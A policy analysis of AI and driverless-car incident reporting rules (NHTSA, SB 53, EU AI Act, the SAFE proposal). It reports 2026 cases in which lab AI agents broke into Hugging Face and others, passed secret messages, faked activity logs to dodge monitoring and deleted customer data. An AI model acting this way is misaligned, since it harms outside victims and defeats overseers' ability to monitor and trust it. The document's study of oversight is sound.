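A government can order companies to report incidents, and can fine those that don't, instead of relying on their goodwill. Makers of self-driving cars in the United States have been under such an order since 2021, longer than any other part of the AI industry. Laws for the most powerful general-purpose models are newer and require reports of far fewer events.

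### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued the order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers driverless systems, which do all of the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person remains responsible.

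A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist being hit. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious driverless crashes go into a monthly report if they probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, as do some that caused less, such as when the driverless car hits another vehicle.

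A company's deadline for reporting a crash starts when it hears of the crash from any source, including a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the claim. This partly solves the problem Arlen identified, because a company that avoids examining its own cars still has to report crashes it hears about from other people.

Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Hiding a single crash for a year could cost about $10 million. The order sets no fine for the crash itself, though a report can lead NHTSA to investigate a defect.

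It also offers companies no immunity and little privacy. NHTSA publishes most of each report, and companies can ask it to withhold only the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened, which is probably the most useful part for other manufacturers.

NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving driverless systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had a great many cars with driver assistance on the road and received crash data from them automatically, while some other manufacturers might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla's higher count therefore doesn't show that its cars were more dangerous. Even when the law requires a report, the count depends heavily on what each company can detect.

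Later figures have other problems. On its crash data page, NHTSA notes that companies sometimes classified driverless systems as driver assistance, and vice versa. The 2025 version of the order also significantly eased some reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, so a drop in reports after June 2025 wouldn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

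### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car, owned by General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped, but failed to detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, prosecutors told Local News Matters (2024).

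Cruise filed the report NHTSA's order required but left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. Cruise admitted this and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets agreed terms. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the agreement lasts three years. Officials gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself and offering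 to cooperate after the false report, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

The two federal fines, $2 million in total, punished Cruise for what it told the regulator about the crash, not for the crash itself. Another driver had caused the first collision. An honest report would have led to awkward questions about why the car started moving again, but not to a criminal charge. The permit suspension is harder to classify because California cited both the danger and the misrepresentation.

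A regulator can therefore punish a company for not fully reporting an incident without punishing it for the incident. It is less clear whether this makes companies more honest. NHTSA's fines were already in place when Cruise filed its incomplete report. But a company that reports fully because it fears a fine doesn't make the news, so one well-known failure is weak evidence of how often the threat works.

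Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Fining Cruise did not protect any of those employees who might have wanted to speak up.

The dragging was also likely to become public eventually, because it happened on a city street, emergency crews attended, and the car's cameras recorded it. But when an AI model misbehaves in a laboratory, the only evidence may be a transcript that the developer controls.

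### Rules for the most powerful models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first US law requiring "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, to report incidents. It took effect in January 2026 and places extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither has produced any required reports yet. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison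 Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

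| | US crash order | California SB 53 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with the system switched on that causes injury or certain damage | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
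| Deadline | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Mostly published | Closed to public records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
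| Largest fine | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | Set by member states | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Protection for a company that reports | None | None, though the law excuses reasonable misstatements made in good faith | No immunity, but authorities consider whether a company reported its own violation | No immunity, but the Commission considers commitments made under the Code |

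Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers under it until August 2026. Article 73 was originally due to apply from that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so under this proposal it would have little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

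None of these rules offers immunity. The EU Act comes closest to the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. When national authorities set a fine, it requires them to consider whether the company reported its own violation. The Act doesn't specify how much reporting should reduce the fine, so a company can't calculate the benefit in advance.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and it breaks into another company's servers and copies some files, but injures nobody. Several models did much the same in 2026.

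SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the developer would have to check the break-in against each. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in meets none of these tests, which leaves only the fourth kind, concerning deception.

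State officials reached the same conclusion about the best-known case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a hearing in August 2026, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the similar break-ins Anthropic and Meta disclosed didn't trigger the law either.

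The reporting threshold is far lower for driverless cars than for general-purpose AI models. If a driverless car scrapes a parked van, the crash has to appear in a monthly report even if the repair costs less than $1,000. California's property damage threshold for general-purpose models is $1 billion. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Under the office's reading of the law, California had no right to a report on the best-known break-in by an AI model.

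The outcome would probably be different under the EU's Code of Practice, which includes cyberattacks among the cybersecurity breaches that developers should report within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. It is less clear how this applies to a research model that the developer has never released in the EU. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because a general-purpose model under test is not a high-risk system on the market.

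SB 53 also puts no reporting duty on deployers. The hosting firm whose agent deleted a customer's invoices would not have to report the incident to California, and neither would the agent's developer. PocketOS's loss of a live database wouldn't have been reportable either. Under the EU Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident involving a high-risk system must tell both the provider and the authorities, but an ordinary coding agent wouldn't usually be high-risk.

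### When a report depends on what the model meant

The fourth kind of incident in SB 53 occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if no one is injured, unless the deception happened during an evaluation designed to produce it.

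KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception appears only in the law's deception clause and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

This could matter because of what METR reported after the state official spoke on 10 August. According to Mission Local, METR said in late August that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to defeat monitoring. If so, whether OpenAI had to report depended on whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

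Suppose a developer's internal agent deletes a log that a monitor was about to read. If the agent did so to hide an earlier action, the developer may have to report it. If the agent was clearing disk space and didn't know what the log was for, it didn't deceive anyone, and there is nothing to report. The log is gone in both cases, and the developer decides which explanation is right.

The developer has an obvious interest in choosing the innocent explanation. It also has an interest in not investigating, because the 15 days begin only when it discovers a critical safety incident. The law therefore has Arlen's problem, even though it was written to produce more information. A team that reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it wrote before acting) may create a duty to report, which it could avoid by writing "log lost during clean-up" and closing the flag.

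One way around this is to base the duty on what a model did instead of why. A rule could cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, or any change to a monitoring log, just as NHTSA's order covers crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

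Such a rule would cover many harmless events, such as an agent overwriting a log by accident, and the state would need enough staff to sort through the reports. But a reviewer outside the company could then judge the model's behaviour, and the developer wouldn't have to accuse its own model of deceit before reporting an event.

### Whether a $1 million fine is enough

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own published safety framework. The law sets no fine for the incident itself. But the fine for breaking the framework makes reporting riskier for the company, because an incident report may reveal that it did so, and the law doesn't reduce the fine for a company that reports itself. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents,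 but the law sets no fine for them if they don't.

The condition for reporting from the economic models gives a rough idea of how much pressure $1 million creates. Assume that the state imposes no penalty after a report, that the incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, and that the developer loses the same amount through lawsuits and lost customers whoever reveals it. Reporting is then cheaper only if those losses are less than $250,000. (At that level, reporting costs $250,000, while silence costs 20% of $1.25 million, which is the same.)

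Large AI companies could easily lose more than that over a serious break-in. NHTSA's daily fine, charged in full for a year, would make reporting worthwhile for losses of up to about $2.5 million. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, which would make reporting worthwhile for losses of up to €75 million. These figures are upper limits because regulators often settle for much less than the maximum, as with Cruise's fine.

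SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a developer shouldn't lose many customers by reporting. However, the state can pass reports to other agencies, the legislature and the federal government, and the law doesn't prohibit using them as evidence. NASA's promise to pilots was much stronger, since US regulations ban the FAA from using their reports for enforcement.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will make other developers think about this. The state's attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered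 the public* (2026). It doesn't depend on the reporting threshold in SB 53.

*California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that California is seeking a court order changing how OpenAI operates, plus $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing its investigation. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude either that publishing less is safer, given the penalties, or that OpenAI should have said more, sooner, given the accusations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

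### Protection for employees

Staying silent is riskier for a company if its staff can safely talk to the authorities. SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

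An employee who sues has to show only that the warning probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a disclosure is not shown it.

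These are strong protections, but they cover few people. The law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that this definition leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff in other roles, and that the many conditions will make lawsuits slow and expensive. An engineer who maintains a computer cluster might be the first to notice that a model has escaped, but have no formal responsibility for risk.

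California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law. It does little for someone who reports a frightening event that broke no law, and after a break-in below SB 53's threshold, an employee could be unsure whether any law was broken. The EU's whistleblower rules, which the AI Act extends to reports of violations of the Act, also cover contractors and former staff.

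These laws protect someone who exposes the company's conduct, but an employer could still discipline an engineer who admits to switching off an approval step. Even perfect protection for whistleblowers would therefore not create a just culture.

### How many reports have arrived

California opened a confidential portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Neither the state nor the EU's AI Office appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's first official summary, due in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals and similar information. It will go to the legislature and the governor, and the public can't obtain the underlying reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

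A low number of reports from California would be as ambiguous as a low number anywhere else. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The lawsuit provides a rare second figure to compare with public disclosures. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80. If both figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. Few if any of the 80 may have met SB 53's threshold, so the gap doesn't measure compliance with the law, and IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The gap does suggest that an official investigation with legal powers can uncover incidents a company hasn't volunteered,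 although it's unknown whether OpenAI would have disclosed the rest later.

### California's proposed changes

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of SB 53 in September 2026 and asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, said California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

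The resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, are dated 16 November. They would require developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that none of this is binding unless the legislature passes it.

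A 48-hour deadline would let the state warn other companies while an attack was still under way. It would also make reports less detailed, because a developer may need weeks to work out what its agents did. NHTSA's original order required a first report of a serious crash within one day, but its current order allows five. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report, so California could ask for a short warning first and a full account later.

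Another recommendation may make developers more reluctant to report incidents. It would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. A developer's own incident report could supply that evidence. Losing a major model even for a week could cost a developer far more than $1 million, so a fine of that size would do little to discourage silence in the worst cases. The proposals would also require that independent testers have access to the models and that regulators receive the testers' unredacted findings. If the testers found incidents that a developer had not reported, staying silent would become riskier even if the fine stayed the same.

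## Voluntary AI reporting without immunity

The new laws require reports of so few events that most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from people who had no duty to report them, such as journalists, users and researchers. In 2026, two projects set out to collect more reports. One helps outsiders report flaws in AI models, and the other would have companies report what their own agents do. Neither protects anyone from a lawsuit, a fine or an account ban.

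### What the public databases miss

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that AI companies would learn from each other's failures as airlines do. Its editors rely mainly on press reports and submissions from the public. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024. NASA's aviation scheme now receives more reports than that in a day, though many describe small mistakes that would never make the news. The OECD's monitor lists thousands of incidents because it uses software to find them in news articles, but it still includes only those that journalists have heard about.

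Journalists may not learn of an AI incident for a long time. In a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores describes an agent that escaped its limits while Alibaba was training it. A cloud firewall detected the activity, which the team first took for an ordinary security breach. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Alibaba mentioned the episode in a long research paper, and the press took months to notice. Near misses are even less likely to appear in a catalogue built from news reports, because they have no victim who might contact a reporter.

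In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that companies and governments have not added their own records as hoped, and mainly blames liability. A company that catalogues its AI incidents creates a list of harms that could help plaintiffs, who have to prove harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Lawyers at AI companies have good reason to expect that plaintiffs will ask for a company's incident list.

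Many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged outputs, which contain some of the same information as incident reports even if the companies don't call them that. McGregor advises companies to keep collecting this information and to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other companies wouldn't learn from incidents it handled privately.

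McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents. They already collect and share information about software vulnerabilities, and politicians find that much easier to support than a public record that helps people sue powerful companies. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. But starting with security leaves out many of the harms in McGregor's own database, such as a chatbot's alleged influence on a teenager's suicide.

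### A safe harbour for researchers

An outside researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may have to break the developer's terms of use. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Because such research can look like misuse, they suggested that developers either let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

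Some developers have granted part of this. Anthropic, for example, began inviting selected researchers in 2024 to attack its models' safeguards for a reward, but this gives permission only to those it invites. A year after the proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), written by some of the same people, still described independent evaluation as lacking legal protection. It argued that many researchers either kept the flaws they found to themselves or told only one developer, even when the flaws affected other companies' models.

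Besides fear, another reason for this is that reporting a flaw is hard work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they ask for different information, classify harms in incompatible ways and have different rules on anonymity. Even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. An attack that works on one company's model will often work on others, but filling in the forms to report it to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

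Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in mid-2026. A researcher who has found such an attack answers six required questions, with up to 30 fields available for extra detail. The first questions determine whether the finding is a "vulnerability" or an "incident", so the researcher doesn't have to decide. The tool then suggests every developer, database and security body that the flaw concerns, and produces one report for all of them. At its release, though, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

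FLARE-AI reduces the effort of reporting but not the risk. A researcher who sends a signed report to 12 developers reveals to all of them that he or she has been attacking AI models, and any of the companies could respond by closing the researcher's account. Easier reporting therefore makes a safe harbour more useful. If reports rose sharply once delivery worked, without new legal protection, that would suggest effort had been the bigger obstacle.

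### What SAFE would ask of companies

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is aimed at organisations that build or use AI. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed it on 4 August 2026, about a week after Nvidia launched the alliance in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence, look for recurring failures, and publish tests, detection rules and guidance to prevent them.

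Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists a broad proposed membership of developers, deployers, business customers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. The hosting firm whose agent deleted a customer's invoices could therefore join, although California's law doesn't require it to report.

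According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an AI system that does any of the following:

- gains access to someone else's system, or exploits it, without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Developers would also report certain near misses. A developer whose model broke into another company's servers and copied files would have to tell SAFE, even if nobody was hurt. The same break-in would fall below California's reporting threshold.

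The draft also avoids the problem with California's deception clause. It states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company must report even if its model believed that the target was simulated. But the operator's state of mind does matter in one case, when a model is probing a live target. The duty to report then begins when the operator suspects something, so it may never begin for a company that doesn't watch its agents closely.

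The list leaves out much of the damage that agents do inside a company's own systems. Deleting the hosting firm's invoices or the jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues in the company's *SAFE Explained* that SAFE should cover more than harm to outsiders, because most AI activity takes place within an organisation's boundaries.

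Members would then have five deadlines, which the table combines from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Time limit | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
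| 90 days | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

A developer that discovered the break-in on a Monday morning would have to warn exposed customers by Thursday and report to SAFE by Friday. The public 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company that expects to be sued could easily cite the legal constraints to withhold it, so the report may be missing in the cases that did the most harm.

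Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, logs, permissions, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga suggests that security teams ask how much of this they could produce if an agent had gone rogue yesterday. A company that keeps few transcripts may be able to produce very little, and joining SAFE would mean creating records that a court could later demand.

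### Reporting with no legal protection

SAFE offers no safe harbour. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", as quoted in TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a technology newsletter. The developer in the example could therefore report the break-in on time, publish its findings and still be sued by the company whose files its model copied.

The economic condition for reporting shows how much goodwill this requires. Take the earlier developer that would lose $300,000 through lawsuits and lost customers if an incident became public, with a 20% chance of that happening if it stayed silent. If no law penalises its silence, keeping quiet costs $60,000 on average. Suppose confidential reporting reduces its losses to $100,000. Reporting is still $40,000 more expensive, so the developer has to get at least that much back in some other way. (These figures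 are invented.)

Lessons from other companies' reports could easily be worth $40,000, but members receive them even if they don't report their own incidents. The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But a company that shares information about an attack is usually the victim. Under SAFE, it would often be reporting that its own agent had attacked someone else, which is much more expensive to admit.

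A company gains less by staying silent about an incident when the victim already knows. Flores notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. In such a case, a confidential report to SAFE adds little to what the company already stands to lose. But outsiders will probably never learn about near misses, such as an agent testing a boundary and failing, so SAFE would depend most heavily on companies' goodwill to receive those reports. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, expects them to be the most valuable reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Other companies running similar agents would want to know about them.

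### SAFE beside aviation's scheme

The Linux Foundation presents NASA's scheme for pilots as an example of what SAFE could achieve, but the two differ on all the main protections.

| | NASA's scheme | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individual pilots and controllers | Mostly organisations |
| Who receives reports | A public agency with no power to punish | An exchange created by an industry alliance |
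| De-identification | NASA removes names and returns the identity strip | A design principle, with no working process yet |
| Immunity | The regulator waives penalties for inadvertent violations, on conditions | None |
| What becomes public | De-identified reports and safety bulletins | A preliminary report and guidance, where appropriate |

De-identification may be the hardest part of NASA's system to copy. NASA can remove a pilot's name within days because it needs nothing more from the pilot. SAFE would expect a public report after 30 days and an update on repairs after 90, so it would have to know the member's identity for at least three months. The details of an incident could also identify the company. Thousands of pilots might have climbed above their assigned altitude, but only a handful of developers could have lost control of an unreleased frontier model during a hacking test.

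SAFE also gives individual employees little protection, since promising the hosting firm confidentiality doesn't stop a manager from blaming the engineer who passed on a flag.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, has used NASA's scheme. Accascina flew into restricted airspace by mistake after another radio call drowned out the part of an instruction that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Writing in CircleID, Accascina supports the comparison with aviation but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to international public bodies. The founding companies would largely decide what counts as an incident and what evidence matters. Accascina compares this with the body that manages internet names, which was set up under private leadership in 1998 and took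 until 2016 to settle questions about its legitimacy.

Accascina's other objection is about who decides what to publish. A company might claim that something is a security risk when it is only embarrassing, so Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't make the final decision. Public lessons would help developers outside the alliance, who may be running the same software. But companies would have one less reason to join, since anyone could read the lessons for free.

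Flores replied that pilots report because it earns them limited immunity, and doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after so many escapes. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft go off course without waiting for a report, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such leverage. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record "rather than no system at all".

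A shared record would help companies that already want to report, because they would know where to send a report and what to include, but the record wouldn't give reluctant companies a reason to start.

### Still a proposal

SAFE appears to have got no further than a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments around 2 September, when the alliance moved to the non-profit Linux Foundation. December reports of the alliance's newer work, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, describe tools for testing models but don't mention SAFE. Nobody has announced a final text or a count of incidents received.

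The move gives SAFE a more neutral host, but its membership may not be neutral. Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would put two of the draft's five named contributors under one owner.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, some of the most important developers, were also still outside the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, but did not say whether OpenAI was among them. He accepted that some companies would always ask whether sharing was good for business.

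These developers may still share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Forum has its own exchange for information about flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In its slides in NIST's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*, the Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a public authority.

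### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. They divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of event count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

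A system meant for learning would usually collect near misses, allow anonymous reports and send them to a recipient that can't punish anyone. Holding companies responsible requires reports of actual harms, named companies and a recipient that can act against them. SAFE mixes the two. It promises confidential learning without blame, but it also calls for named members, public reports and proof of repairs, and it leaves victims free to sue. Parnes argues that it can work only as a system for learning, because disclosure rules encourage companies to say as little as possible. Parnes cites the US financial regulator's four-day deadline for cyber incidents as an example. SAFE's draft also has a four-day deadline, though for a confidential report.

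Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's scheme, and compared the software that runs an agent and monitors all its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's analysts work from the pilot's own account, while flight recorders are used mainly by accident investigators, who know whose aircraft crashed. Aviation assigns learning and accountability to different bodies.

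AI incident reporting could be divided in a similar way. Regulators would receive compulsory reports of break-ins and other events with victims, while SAFE or a public body would collect reports of near misses in confidence. This would give up some detail about the worst incidents, but companies are least likely to describe those frankly to a voluntary exchange. General-purpose models are used in so many settings that a single recipient would struggle to understand every kind of harm, so there may have to be several.

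Even reports of near misses would need some legal protection. Suppose a developer tells SAFE in June that its agent almost deleted a live folder, and in October the same agent deletes a customer's files. The June report would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the danger and failed to fix it. An industry alliance can promise not to hand over the report voluntarily, but only a law can stop a court from ordering the alliance to do so.

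## How the 2026 laboratory incidents were disclosed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had promised them immunity, and California officials didn't think the state's reporting law covered the best-known case. So the companies had other reasons to disclose the incidents, and the dates give some clues to those reasons.

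### OpenAI learned from the victim

Hugging Face made the first disclosure on 16 July, announcing that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack, so the two companies were probably investigating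 the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before that. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. An alert on 27 June led responders to a security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

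OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The monitors had flagged the right activity and people had looked at it, but the leaders of incident response didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear, though a company's own account might not reveal that.

On 6 July OpenAI told one outside company, JFrog, about the flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had exploited. Security teams routinely report software flaws to the software's maker, but they had no comparable routine for reporting that a group of agents had taken over an internal system.

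OpenAI's first public statement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the 19 July alert. But a reader could easily miss that OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only after the victim's announcement. The statement also described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services.

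Some of the pressure on OpenAI to disclose more came from former insiders. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, who wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI published its technical report about a month later.

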